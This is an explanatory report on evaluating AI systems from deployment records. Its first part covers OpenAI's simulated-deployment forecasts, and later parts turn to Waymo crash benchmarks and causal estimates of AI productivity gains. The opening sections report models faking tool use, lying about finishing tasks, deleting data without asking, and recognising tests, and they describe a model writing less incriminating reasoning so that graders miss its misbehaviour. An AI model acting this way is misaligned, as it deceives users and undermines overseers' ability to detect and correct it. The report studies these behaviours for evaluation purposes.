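Lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as forecast. The simulation also predicted a steep fall in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The rate instead tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. That would be accurate enough for many purposes if a developer could tell in advance which forecasts would be bad.

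Only the first of the two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets are a fair test of the method, because the outcomes could not have influenced them. But the March set did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption or the difficult prompts. The simulation does beat the difficult prompts in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the team had by then corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation.

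The method may be more useful for discovering problems than for measuring them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have exposed it before release. But this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke such rare failures.

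### Why some forecasts missed

A simulation can go wrong because it doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions, such as how its search tool responds (environment error), or because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one (prompt-shift error).

Williams and colleagues separated the effects of prompt shift and the environment by rerunning the simulation after the release with the openings of GPT-5.4's own conversations. Suppose the simulated rate is 6 per 100,000 with the old openings and 8 with the new ones, while the real rate is 16. Prompt shift then accounts for a factor of about 1.3 (8/6). The remaining factor of 2 (16/8) must come from the environment, because the second simulation used the same model and mix of openings as real use.

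Environment error caused the worst misses. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect it came mainly from a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. However, the study measured prompt shift between successive models that people used in similar ways. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that hardly appear in the old logs.

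Misbehaviour rates also changed while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during this period, which may explain part of the change. A shift in the misbehaviour rate after a launch may therefore have little to do with the new model.

### Why real prompts help

A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it then behaves better, the test will make it look safer than it is. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

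Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from several sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests. For real conversations the figure was 5.4%, and for simulated ones 5.1%. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real openings mostly lack these cues because the people who wrote them wanted an answer. (Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from students asking for help with school assignments.)

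It is harder to make a test look like real use when the system is an agent that edits files, sends messages and runs programs. Letting an unreleased agent loose on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and gives that model access to a copy of the original code and a database of past responses. In an experiment with GPT-5.5, a judge saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had neither the code nor the database, the judge chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time.

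OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

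OpenAI notes that the original records came from a mix of models, and gives more weight to the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated transcripts for real ones 42.6% of the time. It also found a similar gap between the models after removing the tasks where either showed awareness. This check only helps if Astra writes down its suspicions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment, given the model's higher awareness.

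Less revealing reasoning also makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because the grader relies on that reasoning. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, it would produce counts of 73 and 34 even if each model had seriously misbehaved 81 times. There's no evidence that the grader's sensitivity fell this far, but using the same grader for both models doesn't rule it out. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls this version-dependent error. To detect it, developers would need to measure the grader's sensitivity for each new model.

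### Can outsiders do this with public data?

ChatGPT conversations are private, so independent researchers can't replay them. Sheahan and Carroll, who worked on Deployment Simulation at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private logs.

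Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were surprisingly accurate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, they were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the real one. Individual forecasts were much less reliable, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect that a problem has become twice as common.

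Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. With WildChat, errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the others, probably because WildChat contains almost no such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user just said hello. Even the private logs in this comparison were from ChatGPT, which people use for agentic tasks much less than they use Codex, so the method remains untested on the longest and riskiest tasks.

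Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the typical forecast error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because the grader could no longer see that uncertainty in the reasoning.

A public dataset allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, which uses invented scenarios to look for high-stakes misbehaviour such as deceiving users or resisting oversight. For those 11, the ranking based on flagged replies was almost identical to the Petri ranking. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that everyday failures predict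 dangerous ones or only that Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday failures.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with a different grader, o3, and found almost no change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A grader from another company would have been a better check.

### Whose data and whose grader?

Rates from different companies are hard to compare even when they seem to measure the same thing. OpenAI put 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in its "mental health" category, which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Anthropic found severe reality distortion potential in 76 of every 100,000 conversations, a figure about fifteen times as high. But a conversation can contain dozens of replies, and Anthropic's category also includes fabricated information, which OpenAI counts separately. The companies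 used different graders and exclusions too. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show which company's chatbot is more likely to encourage a delusion.

Both studies depend on a company that chooses the sample, supplies the grader and has an interest in the result. Some of Sharma's co-authors work outside Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied the conversations and the grader. Showing that the WildChat test works also required OpenAI's staff and private logs, even though the test is meant to help outsiders, and nobody has such logs for the other companies' models.

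Some safeguards take little effort. OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly, so it couldn't quietly revise them after seeing the outcomes. Sharma and colleagues published their grader's instructions, so others can test them on conversations where the right answer is known.

An outside organisation with confidential access could do more by labelling some of a company's conversations itself. It could check for false alarms by reading only a few hundred flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the outsiders read 30,000 unflagged conversations and found no misbehaviour, the grader could still, by the 3/n rule, be missing up to 10 cases per 100,000, which was the model's entire true rate in the earlier example. A more practical test is to plant conversations with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the grader catches, though the result depends on how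 realistic the planted cases are.

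## Can field records show that an AI system is safer than what it replaces?

A company's logs can show how often its system fails. To decide whether people should use the system, we also need the alternative's failure rate, measured the same way. Driverless cars are a good test of whether field records can provide both rates, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and nobody has run a randomised trial of them.

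Most of the published evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death (3 instead of 58).

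The 95% intervals are roughly 79% to 85% for the first reduction and 85% to 99% for the second. They account for chance variation in Waymo's own crash count, but not for error in the figures of 1,024 and 58. Those figures come from a *human benchmark*, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in Waymo's place. Most of the dispute about Waymo's safety is about this benchmark.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano et al., 2025) covers only 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the comparison found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo says the newer figures use the same methods.

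### How to build a human benchmark

Crashes per mile are counted differently for automated vehicles and human drivers. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions to the police. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

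The two rates must also use the same unit. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo collides with another company's or person's car, Waymo's records contain one crashed vehicle, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If an analyst used 1.9 instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 75% more dangerous.

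Human drivers also fail to report some injury crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that the police never hear about 32% of them, so it multiplies the recorded human rate by 1.47. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Waymo (2026) counts each of the 841 as at least one injured person, so its estimate of people spared depends heavily on the correction. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

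The benchmark should also cover similar roads. Waymo excludes freeways, uses human crashes from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5 crashes per million miles.

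Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates the robotaxis' advantage.

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint. The researchers discarded automated-vehicle crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property, cars under human control and events that were not really crashes, which left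 736 crashes. They then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%), of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The injury figure is close to Waymo's 82%, even though the two teams handled unreported crashes in opposite ways.

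The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Adjusting for the mix of cities barely changes the overall figure. Waymo does a smaller share of its driving in Los Angeles than human drivers do, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%.

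Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about which crashes people would report is subjective. They checked it against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 16% of the crashes they thought people would not report, 42% of the uncertain cases and 68% of those they thought people clearly would report. They conclude that their count was, if anything, too high. But these percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Even if they had missed Waymo crashes in that proportion, Waymo's crash rate would still be more than 60% below the human one.

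The benchmark can vary widely. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's own benchmark was 7.25 in the previous edition of its figures, which ran to March 2026.

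Waymo finds that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS, using its own benchmark and crash counts, finds about 76% fewer. Both estimates suggest that Waymo is much safer than human drivers, but how accurately they measure the difference depends on the choice of neighbourhoods.

### Which drivers should Waymo beat?

Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends including them in its comparison because it wants to measure how robotaxis change the present level of safety. Others might want to know whether the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, but Waymo's crash figures don't show this because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data cover them across a wide range of crash outcomes.

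Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data are fairly good evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people in the newest cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo conducted the study jointly with the insurer Swiss Re.

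Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Of those 31 crashes, 19% caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% when someone was in the Waymo. If that share had been 45% for the empty cars as well, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about three-quarters below the human rate. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82% too.

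Whether robotaxis reduce total injuries also depends on what people would have done without them. Some passengers would have walked or taken a bus, and the cars drive extra miles between passengers. At Waymo's reported rates, the cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before total injury crashes rose. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80%, but this is a miscalculation. If robotaxis replaced no human driving, even a small increase in mileage would add crashes.

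A low crash rate is also a narrow measure of how well the cars behave. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Infobae, says that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. This is a problem of construct validity, because an injury rate can be accurate and still omit incidents such as a car blocking a street. The finding also has limited external validity, since it covers one company on selected streets. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

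### What can the mileage show about deaths?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for a count of zero, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). The national rate has since stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

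Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but this doesn't settle whether it is safer than human drivers. RAND counted deaths across the whole country, whereas Waymo's record should be compared with the rate at which human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes on similar roads. The IIHS data contain 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough to show a lower rate.

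The conclusion depends on how many fatal crashes Waymo's cars have had over the 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. This crash should count even though the Waymo was standing still, because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers in fatal crashes, and leaving them out on one side only would bias the comparison.

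Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes against an expected 58, so they probably also cause fewer deaths, unless the crashes they still have are unusually lethal. But if driverless cars had only 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, researchers would need data from about 8 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the difference directly. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take about 40 years to drive that far.

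### Software updates

Waymo adds together the miles driven by every version of its software, so its crash rate is an average across versions, weighted by how far each one drove. We can treat that average as the current version's crash rate only if we assume that updates haven't changed the rate much.

Pooling crash data across software versions can hide a bad update for a long time. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and then an update triples the rate to 1.8. After another 20 million miles, the pooled rate is only 0.69, so the fleet would still look much safer than human drivers.

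Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them up would make the estimates less precise. This argument is stronger for rare events than for common ones. Between the March and June 2026 editions of its figures, Waymo added about 51 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. That is enough data to detect an update that doubles the number of injury crashes.

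That much driving in one quarter is far too little to show whether an update has changed the rate of serious crashes. At Waymo's past rate, its cars would have about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance. Even if an update tripled the rate, there would be nearly a one in five chance of no serious crashes in the next quarter. Waymo therefore relies on tests before release to decide whether new software is safe, and uses the crash record as a later check on that process.

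### When data were collected for another purpose

Waymo's comparison uses crash reports that the law requires, but it also needs mileage data, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or legal compliance don't by themselves show how capable or safe a system is. A reporting system that a regulator designs to find defects can do that well without allowing a fair comparison between companies.

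Their clearest example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars recorded how often they or their test drivers switched off the automation. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile can mislead, because a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will tend to have fewer than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if its software is worse. The reports also left out some development work, including tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

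Lin and colleagues distinguish several ways such an inference can fail. The recorded event may be a poor measure of the capability (a driver may take over out of caution). There may be no record of how often the event could have happened, or the systems may have worked in different conditions. Companies may also differ in which events they detect and how they classify them. The company with the best data often has a stake in the result, while more independent outsiders can't see enough of the data to do the analysis.

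One proposal is an "evaluation contract", which starts from the claim somebody wants to make instead of from the available data. For a robotaxi, the claim might be that the current version has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. The contract would then specify what counts as an injury crash, who records the miles, which streets and hours are included, how the human benchmark is built, and who can check the work. The company would have to settle these terms before deployment, because it can't recover mileage or conditions that nobody recorded.

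The argument is sound, and the IIHS study illustrates it. To get a useful comparison from compliance data, Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash accounts and use Waymo's mileage. Driverless cars from Cruise, Waymo's former rival, had 41 comparable crashes, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked Cruise's mileage.

The proposed remedy is less developed. Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and don't test it on real data. A contract would make Waymo and IIHS state which human drivers they used for San Francisco, but we still wouldn't know which choice was better. The paper also gives no rule for how close a match must be before a comparison counts as evidence.

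### Incident reports without a denominator

Infobae also reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months, according to federal records. We can't judge safety from this count without knowing the miles driven. A growing fleet can have more crashes each quarter while becoming safer. For example, Waymo's total injury crashes rose from about 156 to 183 between March and June 2026, while the rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles.

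Crash counts also depend on who files reports, fleet size and the reporting rules. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on each Cruise crash, so a tally of reports would have counted every crash at least twice. Tesla accounts for most reports about driver-assistance systems, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to higher risk per mile. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, which would reduce the count even if the cars drove as before.

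Medicine has worked with this kind of data for decades. Doctors, patients and drug companies send reports of suspected side effects to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the reports don't record how many people took the drug without trouble. Doctors who have just read about a side effect are also more likely to notice and report it. Regulators therefore use the reports to find *signals* (possible problems that deserve a proper study) rather than to estimate risk.

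One common method compares proportions. If liver damage makes up 5% of the reports about a new drug but 1% of those about other drugs, the ratio of 5 is a signal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) takes a similar approach to driverless cars by comparing their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports, but it does not measure how often the cars crash.

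Such a ratio would be misleading as a measure of risk, as Waymo's figures show. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48% lower than the human rate, yet these crashes make up about 48% of its injury crashes and about 17% of those in the human benchmark, a ratio of nearly 3. Their share is larger only because other types of crash have fallen even more, with intersection crashes down by 96%. Engineers can still use the ratio to see which type of crash has improved least.

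Most public records of AI incidents outside transport are even less complete. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than a thousand incidents, relies largely on news coverage that people submit and editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically scans news articles for incidents. Both can show that a kind of failure has happened and provide cases to investigate. But a failure is more likely to be included if it is dramatic, involves a famous company or happens in a country with many journalists. A rise in the count might reflect more failures, more use of AI or more press interest.

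Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

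These duties should produce more consistent records than news coverage does. But providers of high-risk systems only have to report an incident once they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, which is easier when a machine injures a worker than when someone follows bad advice at home. The reporting duty also doesn't require a count of how often people used the system.

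The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to fix the same omission for driverless cars by requiring every company to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation. They also want one record marked as the main one for each crash, and the injury scale that police use. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". An AI regulator could ask providers for the number of conversations or completed tasks, broken down by model version and type of use. Providers that bill by usage already have much of this information.

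## Can deployment data show that AI caused a change?

Office workers usually choose whether to use an AI tool, whereas Waymo decides where its cars drive. Workers who use the tool usually differ from those who don't, so a company that wants to know whether AI has raised its output has to estimate from its records how much the users would have produced without the tool (the counterfactual).

### Comparing changes instead of levels

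Suppose some teams in a company adopt an AI tool and others don't. The figures are projects finished per quarter.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Gap | 2 | 4 | +2 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change. The adopters gained 3 projects and the other teams gained 1 without the tool, perhaps because the quarter was busy, so the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2. Looking only at the adopters would give 3, because it doesn't subtract the other teams' gain. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would give 4, which includes the adopters' earlier lead of 2.

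This estimate is right only if the adopters would also have gained 1 project without the tool, an assumption known as *parallel trends*. The assumption fails if the teams that adopt early are the ones already improving. Suppose the adopters had been gaining 2 projects a quarter for the past year. They would probably have reached 12 anyway, so the tool added only 1. If they had been gaining 3, the tool added nothing. The calculation would give 2 in both cases.

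Earlier records can expose this problem. If the gap between the groups was steady for several quarters before adoption, parallel trends are more believable. But a steady gap can't rule out another change that starts in the same quarter as the tool. For example, a new manager might buy AI subscriptions and also cancel half the meetings.

The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without AI, both groups would have grown by the same number of projects or by the same percentage. The non-adopters' rise from 8 to 9 is 12.5%. If the adopters would also have grown by 12.5%, they would have reached 11.25, and the effect is 1.75 projects instead of 2. This choice matters more the further apart the groups start.

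The best-known early application to generative AI is by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*. A company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant at different times, so agents who were still waiting could show what would have happened without it. Among 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most experienced became slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. (In the first version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% overall and 34% for novices.)

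A staggered roll-out is usually better evidence than voluntary adoption because an agent's enthusiasm has less influence on when she gets the tool. Managers may still give it to promising teams first, though. The 15% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the assistant is at least three years old, but differences between agents remain. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, response times fell by about 12% in one group of customer-service agents and rose by about 9% in another.

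### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* (packages of code changes submitted for review) that each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal.

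To find out how much of this was due to AI, He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change among co-workers whose use of AI had stayed the same. They had enough data on 451 adopters and 113 people who apparently never adopted. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been badly misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the parallel-trends assumption.

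The estimate depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | Average gain after adoption |
|---|---|
| Own earlier output, with one adjustment for the period after June 2025 | 42% |
| Same, but adjusting for each calendar month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted (two methods) | 14% and 18% |

Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Econometricians developed these methods because a standard analysis can mislead when people adopt AI at different times. Suppose Ana adopts it in January and Ben in June. A standard analysis uses Ana as part of the comparison for Ben, but if her output is still rising as she gets better with AI, Ben's gain will look too small. The newer methods leave Ana out of Ben's comparison group.

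He and colleagues think the stricter estimates are too low. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, and these methods treat any rise that adopters and non-adopters share as unrelated to AI. A comparison group is meant to remove shared changes, but this works only if its members aren't using AI, and 36 of the 113 non-adopters had written pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made. When the researchers counted these people as adopters and corrected other people's starting dates, the 42% estimate rose to 51%.

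He and colleagues prefer an estimate of a 46% gain in output by April 2026. It combines an immediate jump of about 12% with a larger part that grows with the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated. The second part is much weaker evidence that AI caused the gain. Someone who ships a lot of code will also accumulate a lot of AI-written code, whichever causes the other, so He and colleagues call it an association. AI probably raised output at this company, which had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, but the records don't show that AI doubled output.

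### When everyone changes on the same day

If a company gives a tool to all its staff at once, researchers have no non-adopters to compare them with. They can instead use an *interrupted time series*, in which they extend the earlier trend and measure how far the later figures depart from it. Suppose a support centre resolves 100, 102, 104 and 106 cases a day in four successive months, then introduces an assistant and resolves 113 a day the next month. Extending the trend gives 108, so the estimated effect is 5 extra cases a day, rather than the 7 found by comparing with the month before.

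A before-and-after comparison can mislead if it ignores the earlier trend. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counts new apps before and after coding agents became widely available in February 2025. Google Play had about 42,000 new apps in January 2025 and about 60,000 a month by mid-2026. Because the number had been falling from over 120,000 a month in 2020, the break in the trend is larger than the before-and-after difference. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the rise began in 2024, before coding agents were widely available.

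The method assumes that nothing else changed at the time of the interruption. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 10% after the June 2025 announcement, after adjusting for individual adoption, but any other company-wide change that month would have looked the same in the data. He and colleagues also looked for jumps after three releases of new Claude models. As a *placebo test*, they repeated the analysis with a pretend release in August 2025 and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. This suggests that the method was detecting a general rise in AI use. The test was imperfect because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that August.

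Demirer and colleagues are more willing to credit new models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain shrank and levelled off over the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Gradual learning would not easily explain such a sudden rise. But these users had all started at about the same time, so they gained practice as the models improved, and the data end soon after the release.

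### Writing down the trial first

Many mistakes in observational studies come from comparisons that no trial would make. *Target trial emulation*, a method from epidemiology, guards against them. The researcher writes down the randomised trial she would have run and then imitates it with existing records. To study whether an AI support assistant affects resignations, the trial might enrol support staff who have worked for six months and never used it. Some would start using it on the day they enrol and the others wouldn't, and the researcher would count resignations in both groups over the next six months. Because the staff in the records weren't randomly assigned to use the assistant, she also has to adjust for confounding.

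Fixing a common starting day for users and non-users prevents a large error. Suppose a company hires 120 agents, and the assistant has no effect on whether they stay. Sixty leave within six months without having tried it. Of the sixty who remain, half then start using it, and ten from each half leave in the next six months. Comparing everyone who ever used the assistant with everyone who never did would show 10 of 30 users leaving, against 70 of 90 non-users. Starting the comparison at month six shows 10 of 30 leaving in each group.

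An analyst who sorts everyone by whether they ever used the assistant will find that 10 of 30 users left within the year (33%), compared with 70 of 90 non-users (78%). The assistant had no effect, but this comparison makes it seem to have more than halved resignations. It counts the users' first six months as time with the assistant, although they hadn't started using it yet. No user could have resigned in those months, because anyone who did never became a user. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. The imitated trial counts resignations only from six months onward, and finds that 10 of 30 people left in each group.

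A trial would also keep people in the group they started in. He's main model instead counts any month without recorded AI use as a month without AI, even for someone who adopted it long ago. A developer on holiday for most of August will write few pull requests and may not open the AI tool at all. Months like this lower the average for months without AI, which could make the 42% estimate too high.

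Demirer and colleagues apply a similar principle when they choose a comparison developer for each adopter. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the comparison developer must also have submitted a pull request on the matching date. The researchers also match on activity over the previous 12 weeks. But a common starting day can't remove confounding by unrecorded factors such as ambition.

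### More code, but how much more software?

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, with interactive agents such as Claude Code, which write and edit code alongside the developer. They also studied autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone.

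Each comparison developer's figures came from exactly one year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, as those in He's study did, and going back a year reduces this problem. However, any other change in programming during that year can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

These are the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a version packaged for people to use.

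| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Interactive agents appear to have multiplied output by more than eight when it is measured in lines of code, but to have raised it by a fifth when it is measured in releases. Both figures could be accurate, but a company that sells software presumably cares more about releases.

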